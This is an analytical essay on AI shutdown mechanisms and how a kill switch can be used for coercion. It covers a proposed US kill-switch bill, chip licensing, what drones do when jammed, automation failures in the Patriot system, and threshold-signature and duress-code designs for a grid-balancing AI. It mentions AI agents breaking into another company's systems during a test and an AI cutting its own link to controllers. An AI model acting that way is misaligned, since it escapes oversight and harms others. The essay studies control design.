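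The secretary of homeland security would decide whether one of these had happened, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The secretary could then order a proportionate response, from suspending some accounts to a complete shutdown, and would have to report to Congress. A company that disobeyed could face fines of up to $20 million a day.

This law counts as regulation under both of the inspector's tests, since its triggers concern the system's own behaviour and apply to every large company. But it could still be abused, because only one trigger requires anyone to have suffered harm. An official could apply the law to a dispute like June's by arguing that a jailbroken model is pursuing an unintended goal.

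The appeal process also favours whoever ordered the stop. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The bill sets no expiry date for the order, so the secretary can prolong a shutdown by doing nothing. The company can go to the federal appeals court in Washington, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

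The largest companies could have the opposite advantage. A fine of $20 million a day comes to $7.3 billion a year. A company that earned more than that from a system would lose more revenue by shutting it down than it would pay in fines for keeping it running. Refusing to shut down would be less attractive than these figures suggest, because a shutdown would save the company the system's running costs and the government could take a company that refused to court. But a company whose system had become essential might hope that the government would settle before a judge ruled.

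The bill partly accounts for dependence. When writing the rules on shutdown capability, the secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving users to a backup or an earlier version. But the bill doesn't require that a backup exist.

The bill's triggers apply only outside structured testing, and this exemption may also matter. Lieu said on 6 August that the recent break-ins by AI agents made it urgent to pass the bill this year, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and lawyers could argue over whether an attack on another company's computers still counts as part of the test. The secretary does not yet have this power, because the bill is still in committee, according to PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*.

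### Chips that somebody else can turn off

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, but smugglers get round the restrictions. In May 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, proposed that chips should report their location and not start without a proper export licence. The Chip Security Act, which the Republican senator Tom Cotton introduced the same month, would in its original form have required chips to verify their location and exporters to report any that had been diverted. Knowing where a chip is does not let anyone turn it off, so Cotton's bill would have given the US government much less leverage than Foster's proposal.

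Chinese officials were suspicious of both ideas. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the chipmaker Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The following week Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips had no kill switches and should not have any.

Reber mainly objected that a built-in way to disable a chip is a permanent weakness that hackers or hostile governments would eventually find. He pointed to the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s that gave the government a way to read private messages. Researchers found flaws in it. He also rejected the comparison with phones that people can wipe remotely after a theft, because the phone's owner controls that feature. This difference matters for coercion because nobody can threaten an owner with a switch that only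 the owner can use.

Nvidia had a commercial reason to object, because it sells chips around the world and would lose business if customers distrusted them. Its security argument is also weaker against the expiring licences that Petrie and others propose than against a secret back door, because outside experts could examine a published design. But somebody would still hold the key that signs the licences, and a thief or a government could take it.

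Supporters can reply that export controls without such a mechanism stop working once a chip has left the country. But the power to disable chips after export also worries honest buyers. Suppose a country owns 100,000 American chips and buys another 20,000 each year. If Washington refuses to sell it any more, the country's AI industry stops growing but keeps the 100,000 it has. If Washington can also let the licences lapse, the country could lose the use of all its chips within a month. V is then the value of everything that runs on them.

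A government that disabled smuggled chips would be enforcing regulation, because the smuggler never had a right to them. It would be coercing an ally if it disabled the ally's lawfully bought chips to win a dispute about tariffs or fishing. The same hardware would allow both, so a buyer has to decide whether to trust a government whose leadership may change several times during the life of a data centre.

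Foreign customers already face this problem with AI models that run on American computers, because the June order cut them off without any special chips. A technology industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) said customers abroad would find it harder to commit to American AI if they believed Washington could disable it. If enough of them buy elsewhere, the United States will have less leverage and less ability to stop a dangerous system.

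## What should an armed system do when its link is cut?

An armed drone that loses its controllers' signal can do harm whether it stops or carries on, whereas the main danger with a hospital's AI system is that it stops. The drone also flies near an enemy who is trying to cut the signal, usually by jamming, which means drowning out a radio link with noise. If drones stop whenever they lose contact, the enemy can disarm them without shooting at them, but if they attack anyway, nobody can call them back.

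### Return, wait, land or carry on

| Default on silence | What the drone needs | What an enemy gains by jamming | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to base | Fuel and a way to navigate | The attack fails | False navigation signals lead it elsewhere |
| Hold, by circling and waiting | Fuel | Delay, and an easy target | It runs out of fuel and needs another default |
| Land or disarm | Somewhere to come down | The attack fails, and the enemy may capture the drone | It comes down on people |
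| Continue to a target the operator chose | Sensors that can follow the target | Little | The situation has changed since the operator chose |
| Continue and choose a target | Software that can tell soldiers from civilians | Little | Nobody can correct a mistake |

Designers can combine these responses. A surveillance drone might circle for five minutes in case the fault clears and then fly home. A cheap attack drone has fewer options, because it destroys itself when it hits its target and may not carry enough fuel to come back.

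A harmless default can also fail. In August 2010, an uncrewed US Navy Fire Scout helicopter lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. Its software should have sent it back to base, but because of a fault it flew on into restricted airspace near Washington before its operators regained control.

Russia had a more expensive failure on 5 October 2024, when one of its fighters shot down a Russian S-70, a large stealth combat drone, over Ukraine. Overt Defense's *Prototype Russian S-70 Stealthy Drone Crashes In Eastern Ukraine* (2024) repeats a claim by Russian pro-war bloggers that the drone had stopped responding to commands on a trial flight, and that the fighter accompanying it fired after attempts to restore control failed. Euromaidan Press' *UK intel* reports that British defence officials also thought Russia had probably lost control of the drone and chosen to destroy it. TWZ's *Why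 Did Russia Just Shoot Down Its Own Fighter-Sized S-70 Hunter Drone* notes that the drone was apparently carrying weapons for attacking ground targets.

If the bloggers were right, the fighter served as the drone's kill switch. It kept the S-70 from flying any further, but the wreckage came down where Ukrainians could photograph it. No air force could send a fighter behind every drone.

### Drones that carry on under jamming

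Many drones in Ukraine now combine a human pilot with software that takes over near the target, where jamming is often strongest. In June, *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reported that people still flew the drones by hand, while neural networks recognised objects and steered the last stretch. In August, *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (Babych, 2026) cited an analyst from Ukraine's 413th Raid drone regiment, who said that Ukraine was increasingly using drones that can finish a mission after jamming cuts them off from their operator.

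Long-range drones such as the Geran, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed, can find their own way to a target, so Ukraine has to jam their satellite navigation instead of an operator's link (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front*). Russia has responded with antennas that resist jamming. It has also given some Gerans stored images of the terrain to steer by (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*). UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* reports that jamming over Kyiv blocks Shaheds that rely on satellites or radio, but that autonomous ones still hit the city.

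The Molniya, a smaller Russian drone, may go further. *Russia's Cheap Molniya Drone Is Learning to Strike Without Being Steered* (Litnarovych, 2026) describes one that hit a Ukrainian facility in the summer of 2026. It had a camera and a computer but no antenna for an operator, so nobody could have called it back, even without jamming.

The reports on the Geran, Shahed and Molniya all rely on one man, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister who has good reason to draw attention to new Russian weapons. The missing antenna is evidence that no operator was steering the Molniya, but it does not show how the drone picked its target. For example, somebody could have loaded a picture of the building before launch. Valle writes that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable for an army.

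### Why each side wants more autonomy

Suppose two armies each launch 100 drones, and 80 of each army's drones would hit their targets if every link held. Jamming cuts half of each army's links. An army whose drones stop when they lose their link gets 40 hits, while an army whose drones continue gets 80. But drones that nobody can correct make mistakes, such as hitting a bus or a unit that has just surrendered.

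Each army scores a point for every hit it makes and loses a point for every hit it suffers. If an army lets its drones continue, both armies lose 15 points because the drones' mistakes kill civilians and make the war harder to end. In the table, army A's score comes first.

| | B's drones stop | B's drones continue |
|---|---|---|
| **A's drones stop** | 0, 0 | −55, 25 |
| **A's drones continue** | 25, −55 | −30, −30 |

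A does better by letting its drones continue, whatever B's drones do. If B's stop, A scores 25 instead of 0, and if B's continue, A scores −30 instead of −55. B faces the same choice, so both armies let their drones continue and score −30 each, although they could have scored 0 each by both stopping. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Whatever the other side does, an army gains 25 points by switching its drones from stopping to continuing when their link is cut, because they make 40 more hits and lose 15 points through mistakes. Continuing would add far fewer hits if the enemy couldn't jam the link. If each drone trailed a fibre-optic cable to its operator, and 75 out of 100 hit their targets even with a default of stopping, letting them continue would add only 5 hits and still lose 15 points through mistakes. Each army would then do better to have its drones stop.

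Fibre-optic drones make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych (2026) in *20% to 70%*. Their cable keeps a person in control and gives the enemy no radio signal to jam. But it can snag or break, and it is no use for drones that have to fly hundreds of kilometres.

If drones are set to keep attacking when they lose contact, jamming their links can hurt the side doing the jamming. If two governments agree to a ceasefire while drones are in the air, a jammer that is still running could block the order to turn back. The drones would carry on, like bombers with orders to attack unless recalled. Their government would have the same difficulty as Iran's in March 2026, when its foreign minister said that isolated units were acting on old instructions.

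### Limits on area, time and target

Armies can also let drones carry on within limits. Suppose a drone that loses its link may attack only a target its operator has already chosen, inside a marked area and within the next ten minutes. It will miss some opportunities, so continuing adds 30 hits instead of 40, but the points lost to mistakes fall from 15 to 3. An army then gains 27 points from limited autonomy, compared with 25 from unlimited autonomy. If both armies adopt the limits, each ends up with −6 instead of −30.

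In this example an army would choose the limits without a treaty, but only because its own drones' mistakes hurt it as much as they hurt the enemy. If most of the victims were on the other side and the mistakes did the army only a third as much harm, it would gain 35 points without limits and 29 with them. An agreement might then be necessary, and it would be hard to enforce because an inspector can't see a ten-minute limit by looking at a drone.

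American policy uses limits of this kind. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires an autonomous weapon to complete its attack within a period and an area that fit its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or get further instructions from its operator, so a weapon with no link has to break off. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the directive lists degraded communications and jamming among the possible causes of failure. But a weapon that stays within its limits may continue its attack without a link, and Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, stresses that no American rule requires a human "in the loop" for every attack.

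The rule for drones used to be more explicit. The U.S. Department of Defense's 2012 directive barred semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what an operator has selected, from choosing new targets if they were on an uncrewed platform and lost contact. The policy section of the 2023 directive has no equivalent sentence. However, a drone designed to start choosing targets when its link failed would now count as an autonomous weapon. In most cases, three senior officials would have to approve it before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary of defense could waive this if there were an urgent military need.

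Much depends on what counts as choosing a target. Under the directive, an operator may select a particular formation of enemy tanks and leave the drone to hit them. Selecting only a model of tank doesn't count as choosing a target, because the software would then decide which tanks to attack. Tan (2026) warns in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

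The question is becoming more urgent for the Pentagon. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the American military's twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the project's leaders have since set deadlines for establishing it. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining "appropriate", so its effect will depend in large part on how the new command interprets that word.

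### One minute to decide

Keeping a person in charge of a weapon achieves little if that person approves whatever the computer recommends. The US Army's Patriot air defence system showed this twice during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by a psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode an operator must approve each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

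In the early hours of 23 March, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base, killing the pilot and navigator. The crew's radar had shown the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar sets, coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide whether to engage. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, most likely because of a power failure that the pilot and navigator could not see.

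In the ministry's account, the crew launched the missile themselves, within their rules, though people sometimes describe this as a failure to override the machine. They had little reason to doubt the computer. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and the computer's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to fit a landing aircraft. If they had waited, the computer would probably have stopped classifying the Tornado as a missile as its flight path changed.

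The battery had also partly lost its own link. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery. British investigators thought a better view of the surrounding airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. The crew were still authorised to fire in self-defence, even though they had lost much of the information they needed to judge when to do so.

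After the Tornado's loss, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that a system in automatic mode could not fire until somebody returned them to "ready". Later in the war, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. The batteries under him were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. Its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Standby had worked as a veto, and the officer removed it without realising that a launcher would fire.

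*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) records that these were two of only 11 engagements by American Patriot units. The other nine were against real missiles. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the same period, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee. The system therefore mistakenly shot down an aircraft on about one flight in 20,000. But enemy missiles were so rare that an operator who trusted the system because of that low error rate would still have been wrong in 18% of engagements.

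The board recommended giving operators more control, but tighter control can stop a crew from firing in time. After the second accident, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific approval, even to defend themselves. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for crews to get approval, and that luckily no more came. An Army general described supervising an automated weapon to Hawley's colleagues as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Hawley doubts that people can do it reliably at all.

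### An American dead hand

A president facing a nuclear attack might have only a few minutes more than the Patriot crew. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, argued that the United States might therefore need an automated, AI-based response system. They wrote that a ballistic missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive from a Soviet-era silo and about 15 from a submarine. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at about five times the speed of sound, might take only six.

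Under Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, the president would decide in advance how to respond to different kinds of attack. An AI system would then detect an attack, choose one of the approved responses and direct the forces to carry it out. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, noted the resemblance to the Soviet Perimeter system. Lowther and McGiffin had already addressed that comparison, arguing that Perimeter was an automated dead man's switch, whereas their system would choose the response based on its own assessment of the attack.

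The American proposal is also more dangerous than Perimeter, which was meant to wait for nuclear explosions. A system designed to respond within a missile's six-minute flight would have to act on warnings from radar and satellites, like the false one of September 1983.

Lowther and McGiffin were less committed to the idea than their title suggests. They called AI "no panacea" and listed three alternatives. The United States could build forces more likely to survive a first strike, such as missiles on trucks and trains. It could strike first if intelligence showed that an attack was coming. Or it could put its weapons close enough to its rivals to push them into arms control. They wrote that the government's choice of option was not their primary concern.

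O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, thought the threat of a surprise attack on Washington had been exaggerated. Russia's new hypersonic glider is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile over a long flight, so it gives a president more warning. Cruise missiles from submarines have threatened Washington for decades. Some American missile submarines are always at sea, where a surprise attack on the capital would not destroy them.

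O'Brien also argued that an automated system's information would be least reliable when the system most needed it. Before a war, an enemy would feed false data to American sensors, and once fighting began it would attack the sensors and their networks. AI has improved enormously since 2019, which weakens his doubts about whether software can handle ambiguous data. But better software can't recover the data a destroyed satellite would have collected. If the system waited for confirmation, it would lose the speed it was built for.

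Finally, O'Brien objected that nobody can hold a computer accountable for millions of deaths. He preferred mobile command posts, backup communications, or submarines carrying letters like the British prime minister's. These seem like better answers to the problem Lowther and McGiffin raise. A president who misses a six-minute deadline may lose bombers and missile silos, but the submarines can still retaliate days later, after somebody has found out what happened.

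### Promises of human control

Several governments have promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a stricter standard than it applies to drones. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima the need for humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

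The Lima statement is a political commitment with no means of checking whether either country keeps it, and Russia was not a party to it. It also leaves open when a human has to make the decision. Under Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, a president would approve a list of responses months before an attack. A government could argue that this approval was the human decision, just as Soviet leaders could have argued that switching on Perimeter was.

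The 2022 American wording is harder to evade because it covers informing the president as well as carrying out the order. An AI system that alone decided whether an attack was under way would violate it. But it was one administration's policy, and a later president can change it. The Lima statement also leaves out the case that led to predelegation and Perimeter, in which everyone with the authority to decide is dead.

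## Which design choices reduce the coercive value, and what do they cost?

Suppose an AI system balances the power grid of a region with two million people and twelve hospitals. Supply has to match demand from second to second, so the system constantly adjusts the output of power stations and large batteries. One executive at the company that runs the system must renew its authorisation with a digital key at noon each day. If she doesn't, the system stops at once and restarts as soon as she signs.

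Without the AI, supply and demand fall out of balance within minutes, safety equipment disconnects whole towns, and the hospitals switch to diesel generators. If such a blackout does £200 million of damage (all the figures for this grid are invented) and the regional government sees a 10% chance that the executive would carry out a threat to let noon pass without signing, it should be willing to pay her up to £20 million. A kidnapper could make the same demand, or could force her to keep signing when the system ought to stop. The police would hesitate to arrest her for anything. If she died in a car crash before signing, there would be a blackout at noon.

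### A slower stop

The simplest change would be to have the system step down over the 24 hours after noon instead of stopping at once. For the first two hours, it sounds an alarm and stops nonessential work, such as trading electricity with neighbouring regions. A signature during those two hours cancels the shutdown. Otherwise, the system hands over power stations one at a time to operators in a control room over the next 22 hours, and then it stops. It has to stop even if the operators haven't confirmed that they control the last station, or they could keep it running forever by never confirming.

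*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a report on chips that can enforce rules about their own use, describes a similar arrangement. A chip whose licence expires can fall back on a simple, restrictive "baseline ruleset". For the grid, the rule might be to match supply to demand and do nothing else.

The chips Petrie proposes would not perform essential operations without a valid licence, so a grid that used them would need a licence that outlasted the handover. Because these licences cover an amount of computing rather than a period of time, an AI that did more computing during a storm would use up its licence sooner, when a stop would do the most harm.

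Stopping the AI doesn't cancel the orders it has already given. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) uses the word "carrier" for anything that can preserve or exercise an agent's authority, such as a queued task, a timer or a password that the agent has passed to another program. An order for a gas plant to shut down tomorrow evening is a carrier, and it could black out a town hours after the AI has stopped. In the paper's design, a coordinating program lists the places where such orders might survive, makes each one reject anything that depends on the old authority, and collects evidence that each has done so.

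A missed signal should never trigger an attack, a deletion or a disclosure. If the system erased itself when the signal stopped, anyone who could block the signal for a day could destroy the system for good, and the executive could threaten a permanent loss. The company might want erasure so that thieves who cut the connection and took the computers would get nothing, but encrypting the stored system with a key kept elsewhere would stop them without creating that threat. Like the man holding down a bomb's switch, an executive could protect herself by arranging for the company's private emails to be published if she fell silent.

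The control room's operators are out of practice, so a stop still causes rolling power cuts that cost £60 million. The most the executive can extract falls from £20 million to £6 million. But an AI that has lost contact with its controllers keeps some control of the grid for another day. This is a serious drawback if the AI cut the connection itself. The early restrictions would then help only if equipment outside the AI's control enforced them.

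### Operators who can take over

The operators could practise running the grid by hand for one day every quarter. With practice, they could get through a week without the AI at a cost of £3 million, mostly from people running power stations less efficiently than the AI does.

A manual fallback, such as the hospital clerks' telephone list, decays if nobody uses it. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that the fallback breaks without anyone noticing. After ten years without a test, the chance that it still works is only 11%. If the operators test it once a year and fix any faults, it is out of order about 10% of the time, and a week's stop costs £8.9 million on average. Quarterly tests reduce that average cost to £4.6 million.

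If the chance that the executive carries out her threat is still 10%, she can now extract at most £460,000. But that chance may rise, because letting noon pass no longer means blacking out twelve hospitals. She would find the threat easier to carry out, and the government would find it easier to believe. At a 50% chance, she could extract up to £2.3 million. A regulator with a good reason to stop the system would also have less cause to hesitate.

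The tests cost money and could cause a power cut. An operator will want to hold them on mild weekdays in May, but such tests reveal little about how a shutdown would go on a freezing evening in January. A legal requirement can't replace the tests either. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) note in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the European Union's AI Act requires ways to deactivate AI systems safely, but they consider the practical effectiveness of such measures debatable.

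A second company could also keep its own balancing system ready to take over. The first company would then have much less bargaining power when its contract came up for renewal. But a second system gives hackers another way into the grid. It is also a poor backup if both companies rent the same data centre or build on the same AI model, since a single outage or government order could stop both.

### An office instead of a person

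The region still depends on one woman's health and freedom. It could instead give the authority to the role of grid duty controller, with deputies who take over in a set order. Killing the controller would no longer stop the system, and the police could arrest her without risking a power cut.

A former controller's key has to stop working when her successor's starts, or she could keep signing for years. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* numbers successive periods of authority, and the numbers only go up. Machines on the grid could use such numbers to reject signatures from earlier periods.

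A line of succession gives people more reason to influence who the successors are. An attacker who has bribed the second deputy only has to cut off the controller and the first deputy. A politician who appoints the controller may not need to threaten anybody.

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), which proposes bodies with the power to veto harmful uses of research, suggests that members serve staggered terms of two or three years, with no more than two terms in a row. Organisations from the affected communities would choose their own representatives. If the grid had five controllers and two seats fell vacant each year, someone who took over the appointments could not fill a majority until the second year. However, this turnover would regularly leave the region with inexperienced controllers.

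### Three signatures out of five

With five controllers, the region can use threshold authorisation, which requires several signatures for each renewal. If at least k of n key holders must approve, forging consent takes k of them, while forcing a stop takes n − k + 1, because that leaves only k − 1 to sign. The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so for a fixed n, raising k makes forgery harder but a forced stop easier.

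The table gives the results for five holders, assuming each has an independent 10% chance of being coerced.

| Signatures required | People needed to forge consent | Chance that so many are under coercion | People needed to force a stop | Chance that so many are under coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 41% | 5 | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2 | 8.1% | 4 | 0.05% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.9% | 3 | 0.9% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.05% | 2 | 8.1% |
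| 5 | 5 | 0.001% | 1 | 41% |

The chance of exactly three is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81%, because there are ten ways to choose three people from five. Adding the chances of four and five brings the total to 0.86%. The lone executive had a 10% chance of being the victim, whichever outcome the attacker wanted.

Requiring all five signatures lets anyone stop the grid by coercing one signer. *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, from the US standards institute NIST, warns that a higher threshold does not directly mean higher security.

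Requiring three of five signatures also handles ordinary absences best. If each holder independently fails to sign on 5% of days, a lone executive misses about 18 renewals a year. A rule requiring four of five signatures fails about eight times a year, and one requiring three of five fails about twice in five years.

In a threshold signature, each of the five holders has only a share of one key. Any three shares can produce a signature, while two reveal nothing about the key. The grid's computers can check the result like any other signature. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invites cryptographers to submit threshold designs, so NIST is still gathering reference material.

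More shares give a thief more places to steal from, and the thief might collect three over several years. NIST describes a defence in which the holders periodically replace their shares, which makes the old ones useless. The thief then has to steal three between replacements.

The 0.9% figure holds only if pressure on one holder is independent of pressure on the others. If there is also a 2% chance of a single event that puts all five under pressure, such as a raid on a shared office or an order from a minister they all answer to, the total rises to about 2.8%. The region could reduce this risk by choosing holders from different organisations and cities.

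It could also require a signature from each of several groups, an option NIST mentions. If the grid company, the hospitals and the regulator each had two representatives, and one from each pair had to sign, the company could not outvote the hospitals. But coercing both hospital representatives into withholding their signatures would be enough to force a stop.

The holders could still commit extortion themselves, but three of the five would now have to agree and share the money, and any one of them could report the others. A more ordinary danger is that each holder signs out of habit, assuming the other four have checked.

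### Starting again

In the original design, the executive could stop the grid on Monday, take the money and restart the grid on Tuesday. A company that wanted to avoid questions could restart a misbehaving system just as quickly. To prevent both, the region could require that reviewers who have no part in the daily renewals approve any restart.

The reviewers would find out why the signatures stopped, examine what the AI did during the handover and look for leftover orders. The AI would then recommend settings for a day, and the operators would compare these with their own before returning control of the power stations to the AI one by one.

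This works only if the stop destroys nothing. Reviewers need the logs to tell a broken cable from sabotage, and they need a saved copy of the system to restart it. Keeping a copy is risky if the AI turns out to be dangerous, because somebody might steal the copy or pressure the reviewers to approve restarting it.

The reviewers also gain some of the power that the executive lost, since they can prolong a stop by doing nothing. They need a deadline of perhaps three days and a rule for what happens if they miss it. An automatic restart would let an attacker bring back a dangerous system by kidnapping the reviewers, while leaving the system off would reward a reviewer holding out for a bribe. The case could instead pass to a second panel, which makes delay less profitable but may lengthen the stop.

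False stops also become more disruptive. If each of the executive's 18 missed renewals had led to a three-day review, reviews would have held up the grid for 54 days a year. With three signatures out of five, the delay would be about one day a year.

### Codes for use under duress

A gang that controls one or two of the five holders can't yet forge consent or force a stop, but the other holders may not know anything is wrong. A duress signal could warn them. Each holder would have an ordinary code and a duress code that an observer couldn't tell apart. The duress code would appear to approve the renewal, but the system would not count it and would quietly alert the police.

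*Ask for Alice* (2023) describes a second secret of this kind as a practical solution when someone physically forces a person to log in. *ARMOR* (2026) suggests adding one to a password system as an extension but does not evaluate it.

Researchers on electronic voting have studied the problem much more closely, because someone may be watching a voter at home. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) defines a voting system as coercion resistant if a voter can cast her vote so that the coercer cannot tell whether she obeyed. Qiao, Arapinis and Zacharias (2026), in *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion*, use a definition with two conditions. The voter's method of evasion must almost always succeed, and the coercer's ability to distinguish evasion from obedience must not exceed a limit, δ. A duress code that raises the alarm but makes the screen flicker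 would meet only the first condition.

*Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson, 2013) describes a system that lets voters give fake credentials to people who threaten them. Each voter receives a secret credential when she registers. If someone threatens her, she gives him a fake one to vote with, then votes with her real one when she is alone. The officials who count the votes compare the credentials in encrypted form with the official list and discard votes cast with fakes, without learning whose they were.

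They wanted to defeat three attacks that earlier systems had left open, and *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, still lists all three:

- In a simulation attack, the coercer takes the voter's keys and votes in her place.
- In a randomisation attack, he makes her vote at random, which cancels out her support for a candidate he dislikes.
- In a forced-abstention attack, he stops her from voting.

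If a gang took a holder's key and signed for her, which is called simulation, a fake key would defeat the attack. Forced abstention is harder to deal with, because a gang that wants the grid to stop will order the holder not to sign, leaving her no chance to enter a duress code.

Juels and colleagues point out that an attacker who can see who has voted can always force people to abstain. The grid company should therefore announce a successful renewal without naming the signers, so that a holder who got a minute alone could sign in secret. If the gang never left her alone, this would fail, and the region would have to rely on somebody noticing her absence. A missed signature could prompt a telephone call and then a visit, and the 24-hour handover would leave time for both.

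Hiding the signers' names also makes it harder to hold them responsible for approving a dangerous system. A sealed record that only a court could open would be a reasonable compromise.

Secrecy protects five holders much less well than a million voters. In a large election, the result reveals almost nothing about one person's vote. But if a gang has told three of the five holders not to sign and the renewal goes through, it knows at least one of them disobeyed. Holders who enter duress codes face a similar danger, because the gang will see the grid start to step down. The system could run normally for a few more hours to protect them, but the gang would then get those hours of operation through forged consent.

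The holders must receive their codes well before any crisis. Qiao and colleagues prove that a large class of voting systems cannot prevent last-minute coercion unless voters and officials have agreed on secrets in advance. They examined Loki, a voting system that was meant to work without stored secrets by asking each voter which of her earlier ballots she had cast freely. A coercer could defeat it by trying the likely answers. A deputy who became a key holder during a kidnapping would have the same problem if he had not already received a code.

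One real code and one panic code may not be enough. Clark and Hengartner, in *Panic Passwords*, assume that the attacker knows how the system works. He can make the victim log in twice with different codes, one of which must be real. If he wants to avoid raising an alarm, he can make her write down both codes and pick one at random, which gives him the real code half the time.

They counter a short attack by locking the account when someone enters two different codes within a certain period. On the grid, this would help a gang that wanted a stop, since locking out three holders would be enough to cause one. Clark and Hengartner see a similar danger in elections, where a coercer could use the lock to keep someone from voting. Giving each holder many duress codes avoids the lock, but if every wrong code counts as a duress signal, any typing mistake will alert the police.

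Even if holders rarely enter a duress code by mistake, false alarms can far outnumber real ones. Five holders enter 1,825 codes a year. If one entry in a thousand is an accidental duress code, there will be almost two false alarms a year. If a real kidnapping happens once in fifty years, only about one alarm in 92 will be genuine, and the police may respond slowly to it.

There is hardly any evidence from practice. In 2009, Congress asked the US Federal Trade Commission to study emergency PINs, which would let a customer at a cash machine secretly call the police. The FTC's *Report on Emergency Technology for Use with ATMs* (2010) found that none of the country's estimated 400,000 machines had ever used them. One proposal was to enter the PIN backwards, which would not work for PINs that read the same in both directions, such as 2222. FTC staff thought emergency PINs might do little to deter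 crime and might sometimes put victims in more danger, but the data were too poor for a firm conclusion.

Duress codes also give insiders an excuse for misconduct. Wolotsky, Husain and Choe (2016), in *Chill-Pass*, note that an insider who misused a system could claim he was forced to. A grid controller who took a bribe to sign could likewise claim that he was coerced and was too frightened to use his duress code.

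### Reasons, deadlines and appeals

Three holders who are under no pressure can still refuse to sign for a bad reason. The region can make this harder by publishing the grounds for refusal in advance. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), which proposes certificates for high-risk AI systems, has four grounds for suspending or revoking one:

- a serious incident
- inaccurate or incomplete evidence
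- a change to the system beyond its approved scope
- a change in the regulators' own thresholds

Each revocation would appear in a public log that anyone could check, so that regulators, insurers and operators would all have the same information.

Such a rule would require grid controllers who refused to renew to give a reason and publish their evidence. Dead or captive controllers can't give reasons, so unexplained silence would still start the handover. But a controller who was found to be free and well and still gave no reason would lose their seat.

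Published grounds can also help an attacker. Someone who wants the grid to stop could hack it to cause a serious incident. Officials could abuse the fourth ground by tightening a threshold during a dispute and then enforcing it. Delaying every rule change by 90 days would prevent this, but would also delay the response to a new danger. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* considers having chips reject improper changes to their rules, but judges this probably infeasible in early versions. It adds that the people who set the rules might not agree to restrict themselves in this way.

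A refusal should also expire. With a working fallback, going without the AI costs £3 million a week, so a thirteen-week dispute would cost £39 million. If each refusal lapsed after seven days, the controllers would have to vote again, with fresh reasons, to extend it. A lapsed refusal would go to the restart reviewers, so a dangerous system would not restart just because the controllers missed a deadline.

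The company and the hospitals could appeal to a court, but if the AI runs during the appeal, a company could delay a justified stop just by appealing. With a good fallback, the AI can stay off until the court rules, provided the court has a deadline. The AI Kill Switch Act guarantees neither the fallback nor the deadline.

### Can a stop matter and give nobody leverage?

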